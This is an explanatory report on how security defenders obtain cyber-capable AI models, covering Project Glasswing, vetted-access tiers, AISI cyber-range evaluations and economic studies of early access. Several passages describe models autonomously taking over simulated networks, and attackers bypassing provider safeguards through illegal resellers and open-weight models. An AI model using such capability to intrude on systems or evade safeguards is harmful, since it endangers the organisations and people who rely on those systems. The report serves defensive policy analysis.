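# Access to Cyber-Capable AI Models for Defenders

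## What is a cyber-capable AI model, and what counts as having access to one?

A cyber-capable AI model is one that can do skilled security work, such as finding flaws in software or investigating an intrusion, largely on its own. Most are general-purpose language models, the same kind that answer questions and write code in a chat window. They become useful for security when a user connects them to tools that let them read files, run programs, and use the results to choose their next step, sometimes for many hours. Both defenders and attackers want them for this work. A defender here is anyone who protects systems or software, such as a company's security team, the maintainers of an open-source program, a security firm, or a public agency.

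Until recently, only a small number of specialists could find and exploit serious software flaws. In April 2026, Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, announced in *Project Glasswing* that AI could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at both tasks. Anthropic did not release the model behind that statement, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public. It gave access to about a dozen large companies and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Defenders therefore have to ask whether a capable model exists and on what terms they can use it.

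### One flaw, from discovery to installation

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use to do something the owner did not permit. In the weeks before that announcement, Mythos Preview found one that had been in OpenBSD for 27 years. OpenBSD is an operating system with a reputation for tight security, and it runs firewalls and other critical equipment. Its developers did not know about the flaw, which made it a zero-day. The term covers vulnerabilities that are unknown to the software's maker and those that attackers exploit before a fix exists.

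Automated tools have searched for software flaws for years, mostly by running a program repeatedly with varied inputs and watching for failures. AI models work more like a human reviewer, reading the code and reasoning about what it would do. For example, Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old vulnerability in FFmpeg, which much other software uses to handle video. Testing tools had run the vulnerable line of code five million times without catching the flaw.

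After finding a suspected flaw, the finder validates it by trying to show that it does real damage, because it may be harmless and even a false alarm takes up a maintainer's time. The usual proof is an exploit, which is code or a sequence of actions that uses the vulnerability. The OpenBSD flaw, for example, let an attacker remotely crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it.

The finder then reports the flaw privately to the maintainers, which gives them time to fix it before attackers learn of it. Anthropic did this for OpenBSD. For many other flaws that still had no fix, it published only a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the details. The hash lets Anthropic prove later what it knew without revealing the details now.

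The OpenBSD maintainers wrote a patch, a change to the software that removes the vulnerability. A patch protects a system only if somebody installs it, and the number of patches has also become a burden. In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, Martin (2026) quoted Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), as saying that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update. Horne also said that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the system that runs most of the world's servers, had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month.

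### Why the same request can serve either side

A developer may ask a model to "find vulnerabilities in this code" in order to fix them before release. Someone with a stolen copy of the code, or anyone who has downloaded an open-source program that a hospital runs, can make the same request and get the same list. OpenAI, which develops the GPT models, uses a nearly identical request to explain why defensive and harmful actions can be hard to tell apart.

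The difficulty remains once the flaw is known. Mythos Preview also combined several vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel into an exploit that gives an attacker with an ordinary user account complete control of the machine. A maintainer can use such an exploit to judge how urgent the fix is, and an intruder can use it to take over a server. Like this exploit, most security work is dual-use, meaning it is useful for both defence and attack. OpenAI has acknowledged that defensive and offensive tasks often draw on the same knowledge.

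Companies that offer commercial models have to decide which requests in this overlap to allow. A commercial model runs on its provider's or a cloud company's servers, and customers use it through an app or an API (a connection for other software), under the provider's rules. Two mechanisms enforce those rules. In a refusal, the model itself declines a request, as it was trained to do. In a classifier block, a separate system that screens requests and outputs for signs of misuse stops the exchange, even if the model would have answered. Neither mechanism can determine the user's intention from the words alone, so providers have started to ask who the user is.

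### Four kinds of access

A team that says it "has" a cyber-capable model may mean any of four arrangements, which differ considerably in who controls the model.

| Kind of access | Who controls the model | Who sees the data | Who can end the access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public version of a commercial model | The provider, with its normal safeguards on | The provider or the cloud company that hosts the model | The provider or the cloud company |
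| Vetted access to a commercial model | The provider, with looser limits for the approved user | The provider or the cloud company | The provider, by withdrawing its approval |
| Product with a model behind it | The product's vendor and the model's provider, which may be the same company | The vendor, and any outside company that runs the model for it | The vendor, or a provider that cuts the vendor off |
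| Open weights on the team's own machines | The team | The team | Nobody outside the team, for a copy it already has |

The provider decides what the public version of a model will do, and it can set different limits for different customers. OpenAI refuses a wider range of security help to accounts it considers higher risk. It can also change the limits from one model to the next. In OpenAI's tests with prompts written to trick a model into giving forbidden help with hacking, its Astra model refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Defenders have no say in these limits, even when their legitimate requests resemble forbidden ones.

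Vetted access means fewer refusals or blocks for users whose identity and purpose the provider has checked. Approved users get either the ordinary model with looser limits or a separate variant trained to be more permissive, such as the one OpenAI built from GPT-5.4. For the later GPT-5.5, OpenAI recommended that most defenders use the ordinary model with vetted access for jobs such as reviewing code, analysing malware and checking that a patch works. It intended the permissive variant, GPT-5.5-Cyber, for people whose authorised work still met refusals, such as penetration testers, who attack a system with its owner's permission to test its defences. Anthropic has offered three tiers of vetted access since October 2026, with classifiers that block less for security professionals who qualify.

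Applicants have to provide information about themselves to get this access. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* asks for additional identification and a description of the professional use, and acknowledges that such checks will not prevent all misuse. The model stays on the same servers, so the provider can keep monitoring it and can withdraw the looser limits even from a team that has built its work around them. Differential access is the broader policy of shaping who can use a capability so that defenders gain more from it than attackers.

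Customers have even less contact with a model when it is built into a product. They connect their code and receive findings or proposed patches without writing a prompt. OpenAI's Codex Security works roughly this way. It monitors a body of code, checks whether each suspected issue is real and proposes a fix. TechRound reported, citing OpenAI, that developers had fixed more than 3,000 critical and high-severity vulnerabilities with the product's help. This kind of product may be the most practical option for a small team without security specialists. The vendor chooses the tasks in advance, which limits what an attacker can do with the model but also excludes defenders with unusual problems, such as an ongoing intrusion.

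An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone with enough hardware can run and modify it. The best of these trailed the leading commercial models by 4 to 7 months on security tasks, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests advanced models. A team that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can keep its code and incident records in-house, and no company can switch the model off. The US standards agency, NIST (2026), pointed out that whoever hosts an open-weight model can get around its safeguards, however well they resist trick prompts. This applies to attackers as well as defenders. A team that rents its hardware is less independent, because the owner of the machines can end the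 rental.

### How fast the capability has grown

AISI has tested AI models on security tasks since 2023, and its results are the most useful public series on the leading commercial models. One of its measures is the length of task a model can complete. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes a set of self-contained exercises in which a model must find and exploit a weakness. Each exercise has an estimate of how long a human expert would need. Testers timed experts on more than a third of the exercises, and experts estimated the rest. AISI uses a model's success rates across the set to calculate the length of task it would complete 80% of the time. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes.

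AISI fits an exponential curve to the results of the best model at each date. If the best model can manage tasks of length *L* today and that length doubles every *d* months, the curve gives *L* × 2^(*t*/*d*) after *t* months. In November 2025 AISI estimated *d* at 8 months, or growth of about 2.8 times a year. By February 2026 its estimate for the period since late 2024 was 4.7 months, or nearly 6 times a year. Results from METR, a non-profit that measures the same thing for software engineering in general, imply 4.2 months over the same period.

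Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, were then well above both curves. AISI could not say whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend, partly because the test had become too easy. Only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes twelve. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even though AISI caps each task at 2.5 million tokens (fragments of text, often shorter than a word), a limit it keeps low so that it can compare models over time. The doubling times are also rough because few human timings exist for the longest tasks and the curve is based on a small number of models. But leaving out any single model keeps the 4.7-month estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the trend up to February does not depend on one unusual result.

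Short exercises give little evidence of whether a model can sustain a long attack, so AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to work through from one machine to the next. "The Last Ones" is a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to capture, from reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The conditions favoured the attacker because the model started with access to the network, nobody was defending it, and there was no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms in a real company. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended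 networks on its own, but left open whether it could attack well-defended ones. A later version of Mythos Preview completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports the first results from Zero Energy, a harder test that the institute spent five months building. Zero Energy simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and AISI did not plant a way in. Each model's only objective was to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research part of the network, and it started without a password. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that finished; an infrastructure fault cut the twelfth short, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains.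 GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time.

The typical GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The five-hour, $50 run that made the headlines was the fastest. Both models formed hypotheses about the network, designed experiments to test them and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range to hold "for a lot longer" (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

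*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists several conditions from the technical report that made the task easier than it sounds. Automated protection ran on the machines, but no security team watched for intruders or responded to them. AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials, because it did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked patches from September 2026 onwards. The network was small, with no cloud services and no real users. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models pose as machines inside the network, so they could reach protected systems without first breaking in from outside. The result is therefore better evidence of what a model can do once inside a network than of whether it can break in. The mistake matters less for comparing models, because GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the same range and made no progress.

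Other conditions worked against the models, which had no internet access and no human to steer them. A bigger budget or better supporting software might have improved their results. AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling" (Geo News, *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*, 2026). AISI also said the findings support OpenAI's rating of both models as "Critical" for cybersecurity. Under OpenAI's definition, one way for a model to reach that level is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

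AISI ran all of these tests with the models' security safeguards disabled. The public gets the same underlying GPT-6.2 Astra model with refusals and blocks in place, and OpenAI reserves a more permissive version for approved security users. How much of the measured capability a defender can use therefore depends on the kind of access they have.

At a doubling time of 4.7 months, a team that gets each new model five months late has one that can handle tasks only about half as long as the newest model can. Attackers gain access to similar capabilities over time, so each month of delay also shortens the period when defenders have a capability that most attackers lack.

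## Does it help defenders to get these models first?

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 to give defenders a capability before most attackers had it. Early access led the launch firms to find and disclose many more flaws. Nobody has yet shown that early access led to fewer attacks, although there are reasons to expect that effect to take longer.

### The case for a head start

Attackers and defenders search the same software, such as browsers and operating systems, for flaws. If defenders find a flaw first, they can fix it, and attackers can no longer use it on systems that install the fix. Attackers who find it first can use it until somebody notices, and usually for a while afterwards. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) cites research in which flaws that attackers were already using stayed unpatched for a median of 9 days after detection and a mean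 of 34.

The capability will spread, since the best open-weight models trail the leading commercial ones by only a few months. The value of a head start therefore depends on how many existing vulnerabilities defenders can fix before it ends.

Giving attackers and defenders a model on the same day would leave attackers with an advantage. An attacker needs one working exploit, while a defender who finds the same flaw has to write a fix, test it, ship it and persuade customers to install it. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) studies this with a game in which an AI company chooses how to release a model, and a defender and an attacker then compete under the resulting conditions. In this game, simultaneous release gives neither side a head start, so the attacker keeps its existing advantage. The paper's real-world example is Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, which used Mythos Preview to find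 and fix 271 vulnerabilities while the model was still closed to the public.

A head start might also discourage attackers from searching for flaws at all. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) models a defender who commits to a level of testing and repair, and an attacker who sees this before deciding how much effort to spend. An exploit that is technically possible may not be worth developing if the defender will probably find the flaw first or will quickly repair the damage. This effect should weaken as searching takes fewer resources, because even a small chance of success can then justify the attempt.

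The head-start argument is that defenders do better with some months of exclusive use than without them, whatever the balance was before. It does not settle whether AI favours attackers or defenders overall. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) collected nine arguments for each side and concluded that the field is too varied for a single answer. For example, defenders can observe and rearrange their own networks, but they also have more bureaucracy and cannot risk using tools that break things.

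The most serious objection is that releasing a fix also helps attackers, because the patch and the notice that goes with it show them where the flaw was. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) argues that AI will get better at turning such notices into working exploits, which would sharply cut the time users have to install the patch before attackers can exploit the flaw. A known flaw also often leads attackers to similar ones elsewhere in the same system, especially when the code of the fix is public.

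*Asymmetry by Design* (2025), an early argument for giving defenders privileged access, predicted that this race would make the usual cycle of releasing, patching and updating less and less effective. It also proposed that companies with very large numbers of users apply AI to their software before release, when flaws can be fixed without anyone having to install a patch. This would not help secure code already in use, where most of the Glasswing work has taken place.

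### A worked example

A simple calculation shows what the benefit depends on. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from any measurement.

Suppose a product contains 1,000 flaws, defenders with a new model find 20% of the remaining flaws each month, and every fix takes one month. The defenders find 200 flaws in the first month, 160 in the second, 128 in the third and 102 in the fourth. Attackers then get an equivalent model. By then the defenders have fixed the flaws they found in the first three months, but not the 102 from the fourth, so the four-month head start has removed 488 flaws, or about 49%. A seven-month head start would give them time to fix six months of finds, or about 74% of the total.

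More generally, if defenders find a share *p* of the remaining flaws each month, the head start lasts *H* months and a fix takes *f* months, the share of flaws removed is

1 − (1 − *p*)^(*H* − *f*)

as long as *H* is longer than *f*. Only the difference between *H* and *f* matters, so saving a month on fixes is worth exactly as much as another month of exclusive access. The table keeps discovery at 20% a month and varies the time to fix. Four and seven months are the two ends of AISI's estimate of how far open-weight models lag.

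| Time to fix a flaw | Removed in a four-month head start | Removed in a seven-month head start |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 59% | 79% |
| 1 month | 49% | 74% |
| 2 months | 36% | 67% |
| 3 months | 20% | 59% |
| 4 months | 0% | 49% |
| 6 months | 0% | 20% |

If fixes take three months, a four-month head start achieves little. A model that finds 20% of the remaining flaws each month would let defenders fix only 20% of flaws before the head start ends. Doubling the monthly rate to 40% would raise that share to 40%. Keeping the original model but cutting the fix time to one month would raise it to 49%.

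Attackers will not reach every flaw that survives the head start, because defenders keep searching. If both sides then search at the same speed and find flaws at random, each surviving flaw is equally likely to be fixed by defenders first or found by attackers first, so attackers find half of the survivors before they are fixed. If fixes take one month, that is about 26% of the original flaws after a four-month head start and 13% after a seven-month one. If both sides had started together, attackers would have found 60% of the flaws before they were fixed, because attackers could still find a flaw during the month defenders spent fixing it.

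In real searches, some flaws are much easier to find than others, so assuming a constant 20% a month probably overstates how many flaws defenders would find in later months. New code also adds new flaws, and each stronger model finds some that the previous one missed. But two sides with the same model are likely to find the same flaws first, which would make a head start more valuable than if they searched at random.

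The calculation also leaves out what happens after the fix is released. If only 60% of the affected machines install each patch, a result of 49% falls to about 29% across all machines, and attackers can now read about the flaw that remains on the others.

*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) treats unpatched flaws as a queue in which each one attracts more attackers the longer it waits. A few flaws with unusually long delays can attract so much activity that the average number of exploits per flaw grows without limit. A company that fixes most flaws in a month but leaves a handful open for a year could therefore be in more danger than its average delay suggests. In this model, defenders need to speed up both discovery and patching enough to outpace the growth in attackers.

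### What early access did at the launch firms

Mosk, an economist at Queen Mary University of London, used the launch of Project Glasswing to test the argument on real firms. The study covers the twelve launch partners, including Microsoft, Google and Apple, plus IBM, which joined in May. It compares these 13 firms with 267 Chinese firms, which could not have joined because Anthropic already barred companies under Chinese control from all its models. Nine Russian firms, which Anthropic's terms also exclude, serve as a further check. They add only 10 vulnerabilities to the data, so the result depends almost entirely on the Chinese comparison.

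For each firm and month from October 2025 to September 2026, Mosk counted the published vulnerabilities in the firm's products. Nearly all of them have a CVE number, the standard identifier for a publicly known flaw. The method, called difference-in-differences, compares how much the two groups changed. If a launch firm's count tripled while the counts of Chinese firms rose by half, for example, the effect of access would be 3 divided by 1.5, or a factor of 2. The regression does this for all the firms at once:

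log(1 + *N*) = firm effect + month effect + *β* × (launch firm with access) + error

*N* is the number of vulnerabilities that a firm published in a month. Adding 1 lets the data include months with no vulnerabilities, since zero has no logarithm. The firm effect accounts for lasting differences between firms, such as Microsoft having far more code than a router maker, and the month effect accounts for changes that affected every firm. The term in brackets equals 1 for a launch firm once it has access and 0 otherwise, so *β* measures the extra change that came with access.

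Mosk estimates *β* at 0.784. Because the outcome is a logarithm, this corresponds to a factor of e^0.784, or about 2.2. A launch firm published about 29 vulnerabilities a month before access, and the estimate implies about 36 more each month afterwards. The estimate is considerably uncertain because the treated group has only 13 firms. A test using only the differences among those firms gives a range of roughly 1.4 to 3.4 for the factor.

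The regression counts every firm equally, which hides how uneven the increase was. Microsoft's monthly count of published vulnerabilities rose from about 100 before the launch to 592 between June and September, and Google's rose from 70 to 671. The counts for CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation hardly changed. When the regression gives more weight to firms with many vulnerabilities, the estimated increase is a factor of about 3.1.

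Several alternative estimates help to show how much of the increase was due to Mythos Preview itself.

| Version of the comparison | Estimate of *β* | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese firms (main estimate) | 0.784 | 2.2 |
| Chinese and Russian firms | 0.785 | 2.2 |
| Launch firms allowed their own earlier trend | 0.687 | 2.0 |
| Separating the effect of Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.486 | 1.6 |
| 26 large non-Chinese firms, up to May 2026 | 0.339 | 1.4 |
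| Pretend launch one year earlier | −0.034 | 1.0 |

The pretend launch checks that the method does not find an effect where there was none. The two lower estimates matter more. Part of the increase seems to come from Claude Opus 4.6, a public model released in February 2026 that Chinese firms also could not use. The launch firms' lead was much smaller over other large firms, such as Oracle, Adobe and Intel, which could use public American models. That comparison has to end in May, before Anthropic gave access to about 150 more organisations, and the effect was still growing then. The central estimates therefore range from a 40% increase to about 120%, and the lower end is the fairer guide for a firm that already has a good public model.

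Firms also do not appear to have inflated their counts with trivial findings. Disclosures of high-impact vulnerabilities, those that allow above-average damage, rose by a factor of about 2.5, or about 23 more per launch firm each month. Disclosures roughly doubled both for flaws that an attacker could exploit over the network without a password and for flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as a missing permission check. A finder can recognise this second kind only by understanding what the software should do.

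A backlog of old reports does not explain the increase either. The median time between reserving a CVE number and publishing the vulnerability fell from 75 days to 22 at the launch firms, whereas clearing old reports would have lengthened it. The firms' own security teams went from about 4 credited finds a month to 32, but that accounts for only about a third of the total rise. Outside reports on the same firms' code also roughly tripled, mostly from people with no credited finds in 2024. Some of these reports may have come from one Glasswing partner checking another's software. Independent researchers had no access to Mythos Preview, so their part of the increase is hard to credit to the model.

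### Fixes and outside researchers

A flood of new findings could have slowed repairs, so Mosk checked how quickly the launch firms fixed flaws reported to them by the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys vulnerabilities from researchers and passes them to vendors. The firms were no slower than before, and the data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Several Linux distributions, which pass fixes on to their own users, still took a median of one day.

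These figures cover only flaws that somebody has fixed and disclosed. Anthropic says its partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws within a month, most of them not yet public, while Mosk's estimate implies only about 470 extra disclosures a month across all 13 firms. The delay may be in the backlog of undisclosed flaws.

The worked example also makes the unchanged speed less reassuring. Before access, the launch firms had fixed only 28% of the Zero Day Initiative's reports within 90 days. If fixes typically take three months or more, the lower rows of the first table apply, and a four-month head start removes at most 20% of the flaws. Companies can often fix flaws faster when their own teams find them, and the 22-day gap suggests that many did. But firms may reserve the CVE number only when a fix is ready, so this gap probably understates the full time from discovery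 to fix.

The launch also changed where outside researchers worked. Many of them earn part of their income from bug bounties, which companies pay for valid reports, and they now had to compete with the companies' own teams and a stronger model. Mosk followed 7,237 researchers credited with finding at least one flaw in 2024. Those who had worked only on the launch firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws in it than researchers who had not worked on it. They reported about two and a half times as many in the code of other non-Chinese firms, and they were as likely as before to be active in any given month.

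If this pattern is real, early access also helps companies that did not receive the model, because skilled people move on to those companies' code. But the decline is small, at about one fewer flaw every two years for the researchers most focused on the launch firms, and part of it may have begun before the launch.

### A wider count of disclosures

Epoch AI (2026), a research group that tracks trends in AI, counted high- and critical-severity CVEs from 21 large software and hardware organisations. These organisations published about 1,550 in June 2026 and about 2,500 in July. July's total was roughly five times the highest monthly total before the announcement of Mythos Preview, which was about 490. Epoch AI first put that earlier record at about 440, but the figure rose because organisations continue to score and correct entries after publication.

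This count supports the size of the increase and shows that it extends beyond the launch firms, since the 21 organisations include Oracle, Adobe, SAP and Samsung. But it has no comparison group, so it cannot separate the effect of early access from the effect of better public models. Epoch AI also notes that more people may have become interested in looking for bugs. Counts for single months can also mislead because some companies publish in batches, as Oracle does with its quarterly updates.

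Individual products show the same jump. According to Cyber Daily (2026), Firefox released 61 security fixes in February, 76 in March and 423 in April, and Mozilla attributed the April figure to its close work with Anthropic and Mythos Preview. Google's Chrome had 378 disclosed vulnerabilities by mid-May 2026, compared with 194 in all of 2025. Browsers are a favourable case for the head-start argument because they usually update themselves, so fixes are installed much faster than on a hospital's servers or a factory's controllers.

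### Did attackers exploit fewer flaws?

Fixing more flaws only helps if attackers would otherwise have used them. Mosk tested this with two catalogues of known exploited vulnerabilities, one from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and one from the security firm VulnCheck. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the launch firms' vulnerabilities within a month of publication. After the launch, that share fell by 0.9 percentage points, or about two thirds, relative to Chinese firms.

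The share of disclosed vulnerabilities that were exploited fell, but the number exploited did not change. Both before and after the launch, about 6.5 of the vulnerabilities that the launch firms disclosed each month had already been exploited or were exploited within three months. At the old rate of disclosure, this was about 1.7% of the total. If disclosures rise to 2.2 times their old level and the 6.5 stay the same, the share falls to 0.8% even though no attacks have been prevented. Mosk calls this effect dilution and describes the decline as "suggestive rather than established".

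The unchanged number of attacks in the first months is still informative, because attacks could have risen with disclosures. Every disclosure gives attackers information, and the new vulnerabilities scored as high as the old ones on a standard measure of how likely a flaw is to be exploited. Public exploit code for the launch firms' flaws also rose by about two thirds, roughly in line with disclosures. The data rule out a doubling of attacks on these firms' products, but not a moderate change in either direction.

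A head start should eventually reduce the number of zero-days attackers use, because defenders will have fixed some of those flaws first. That number has not fallen so far. Mosk expects any fall to come late, because most of the zero-days used between April and September had been developed before the launch. The launch firms disclose only about four zero-days a month, so even a large proportional fall would be hard to detect in half a year.

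The Chinese comparison is weaker for exploitation than for disclosures. Evidence of attacks on Chinese products, many of them routers and cameras, appears a median of 175 days after a vulnerability is published, compared with a median of the same day for the launch firms. Within a three-month window, the study has only eight exploited Chinese vulnerabilities, compared with 59 at the launch firms. A second comparison, with large non-Chinese firms, also shows a decline of about two thirds, though the decline is clear over three months but not over one.

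Some limits apply to the whole study. Anthropic chose some of the largest software makers in the world rather than a random sample. These firms have strong security teams and could use a new model at once, so a small company might gain much less. Chinese rules also require vendors to report vulnerabilities to a ministry within two days and restrict what they may share abroad. The comparison depends on these rules and their use staying the same around the launch. Mosk found no sign that either changed, but public records cannot reveal flaws that never became public. The study also measures what vendors fixed, not whether users installed the patches, so it provides little evidence about how safe users' computers are.

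### The rise in attacks in autumn 2026

Until the autumn, British officials described a similar pattern, with record numbers of patches but no matching rise in attacks. Martin (2026) reported on 22 September, in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, that Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, still expected attackers to gain more in the short term because defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. The agency was more hopeful about the long run in its annual report, which was published on 3 November and which Martin covered at the time. It said that the "structural advantage will remain with defenders", who own their systems and can monitor and change them, but that they would have to invest to realise it.

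On 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI (*Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, 2026). Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026) describes the warning in detail. Organisations in several sectors had reported incidents involving agentic frameworks, programs that let a model carry out an attack step by step. Developers had built these frameworks for authorised security tests. The most common was Artex, which attackers reportedly used to compromise the European Commission in October.

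The attackers ran these frameworks on cheap open models or bought access to commercial ones from illegal resellers. This supports the head-start argument's premise that capability will spread. It also shows that attackers can get around a provider's restrictions, since a reseller's customers never go through the provider's checks. The NCSC did not say how capable the models were, and the attacks it described do not require a model nearly as capable as Mythos Preview.

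According to the NCSC, none of the weaknesses in these attacks were new. Typical examples were a forgotten access key or an unprotected API that nobody had noticed for years, which an agent can now find in minutes. Following best practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency saw. The frameworks are also noisy, so they are fairly easy to detect, although the NCSC warned that later ones might be stealthier.

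The rise is therefore poor evidence that the head start failed. Early access for software makers could not have prevented most of the attacks. Glasswing's launch partners were looking for unknown flaws in widely used software, and finding those flaws would not remove a key that a company had left exposed on its own server.

They do not show that it succeeded either. Attackers may have used old weaknesses because these still worked, which is a simpler explanation than defenders having already removed the new ones. Even the strongest models tend to use easy methods. When models from several leading companies reached real systems during security tests in the summer, most got in by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. In at least one case, in July, OpenAI's models instead combined at least three previously unknown vulnerabilities to break into the AI company Hugging Face, as Epoch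 AI describes, so a model that needs new flaws may well be able to find them.

The warning applies more to the last stage of the process, when users install patches and secure their own systems. The annual report had already noted that even hackers with links to governments often exploited vulnerabilities that victims could have patched but had not patched in time. Software makers can fix such a flaw months ahead of attackers, but customers can lose the benefit if they install the fix too late. If AI also reduces the resources needed for those attacks, an organisation that patches slowly may be worse off than before, even as the software it buys improves.

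The NCSC gave no figures for the rise, so outsiders cannot compare it with earlier periods or tell how much of it came from attackers switching tools for attacks they would have made anyway. Mosk's data barely overlap with the rise. They cover exploitation known by 28 October, and the comparison with Chinese firms over a one-month window includes only vulnerabilities published by the end of August. The study therefore mostly describes a period when few attackers had comparable tools, which is when a head start should appear most effective.

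## How do security teams get vetted access to commercial models?

Anthropic invited the firms in Mosk's study to join, but most security teams that want looser limits now have to apply. As of December 2026, the two main routes are Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program and OpenAI's Daybreak. Both companies loosen their models' filters for approved users in return for closer surveillance. They still block some requests from these users, so LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) overstates the exchange when it describes the models as having no filters.

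### From invitation to application

Anthropic expected the roughly 50 organisations that joined Project Glasswing in April to look for flaws in their own code, test compiled programs without seeing the source, protect laptops and servers, and run penetration tests. They could also scan open-source software. Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in usage credits to cover most of this work. After that, members would pay $25 per million tokens they sent to the model and $125 per million it produced.

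In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that many came from industries the first group had barely covered, such as power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic chose them based on how much damage a successful attack on them could do. For most members, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each new organisation had to meet security requirements before receiving the model.

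This brought the total to about 200 organisations. In the same announcement, Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. It could not reach that many by choosing members one at a time.

Security professionals outside Glasswing could apply to the original Cyber Verification Program, which loosened the limits on Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models but did not include Mythos. Anthropic later gave the public Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos 5 that blocked dual-use security work. These professionals could then use either the strongest model with tight limits or a weaker one with looser limits.

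Anthropic merged the two programmes on 6 October. The new version has three tiers, all of which include the company's most capable models (Anthropic, *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). Existing Glasswing members move to the top tier.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Vetted access is for work that the public models tend to block, such as testing whether an exploit works. Developers do not need it for ordinary secure coding, because the public models will review code, patch known issues and help sort security alerts. The table summarises the rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

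| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, writing rules to detect attacks, validating vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration tests, simulated attacks, development of exploits and attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
| Eligible applicants | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
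| User limit | None by default for organisations | 75 | 25 |
| Evidence | Identity or business details and a description of the work | Proof of an established testing team or firm | Authority to test such systems, and a list of work that Red Team Access does not allow |
| Main security controls | Multi-factor sign-in, frequent replacement of API keys | Phishing-resistant sign-in, company accounts and devices, limits on outbound connections, background checks | The Red Team controls, plus single sign-on and malware protection on managed devices |
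| Target review time | Two days | Two weeks, though high demand is causing delays | None |

The evidence required for Red Team Access depends on the applicant. A company with its own testers must show that it runs a serious security programme, for example with a current ISO 27001 certificate or a paid bug bounty that has run for at least a year. It must name the team and its leader, and confirm that someone with authority over each system approves every test in advance. It must also show the testers' competence with professional certificates, published research or a redacted report from an earlier test.

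An established security firm can qualify with one piece of evidence in its own name, such as a recent credit for a published CVE. A small firm without such evidence needs at least two certified testers, a recent example of client work and a business registration at least a year old. These requirements make it harder to set up a company just to get the model, but they also exclude new firms without a track record.

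Specialized Access is for a much narrower group, such as teams that test flight systems, power grids or transfers between banks. Anthropic reviews every application together with the US government. Running critical infrastructure does not by itself qualify an organisation, and Anthropic advises most such operators to apply for Defense Access.

Every tier prohibits some activities, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data. Anthropic warns that approved users may still encounter refusals and classifier blocks on permitted work. It can narrow or withdraw access if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

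For most of the security controls, the applicant simply attests that it has them, which is easier to scale than an inspection but more prone to error. Anthropic can enforce some of the controls itself. In Claude Console, its site for software developers, a team's access stays inactive until its settings meet the requirements. Defense Access requires API keys, the passwords that programs use to reach a model, to expire within seven days, and will stop allowing them on 15 December 2026. The two higher tiers already prohibit them.

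### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI began taking applications earlier, when it launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February alongside its GPT-5.3-Codex model (OpenAI, *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026). It expected many cyber-capable models, including open-weight ones, to become widely available soon, and wanted defenders to get its strongest models first. OpenAI offered more permissive models by invitation.

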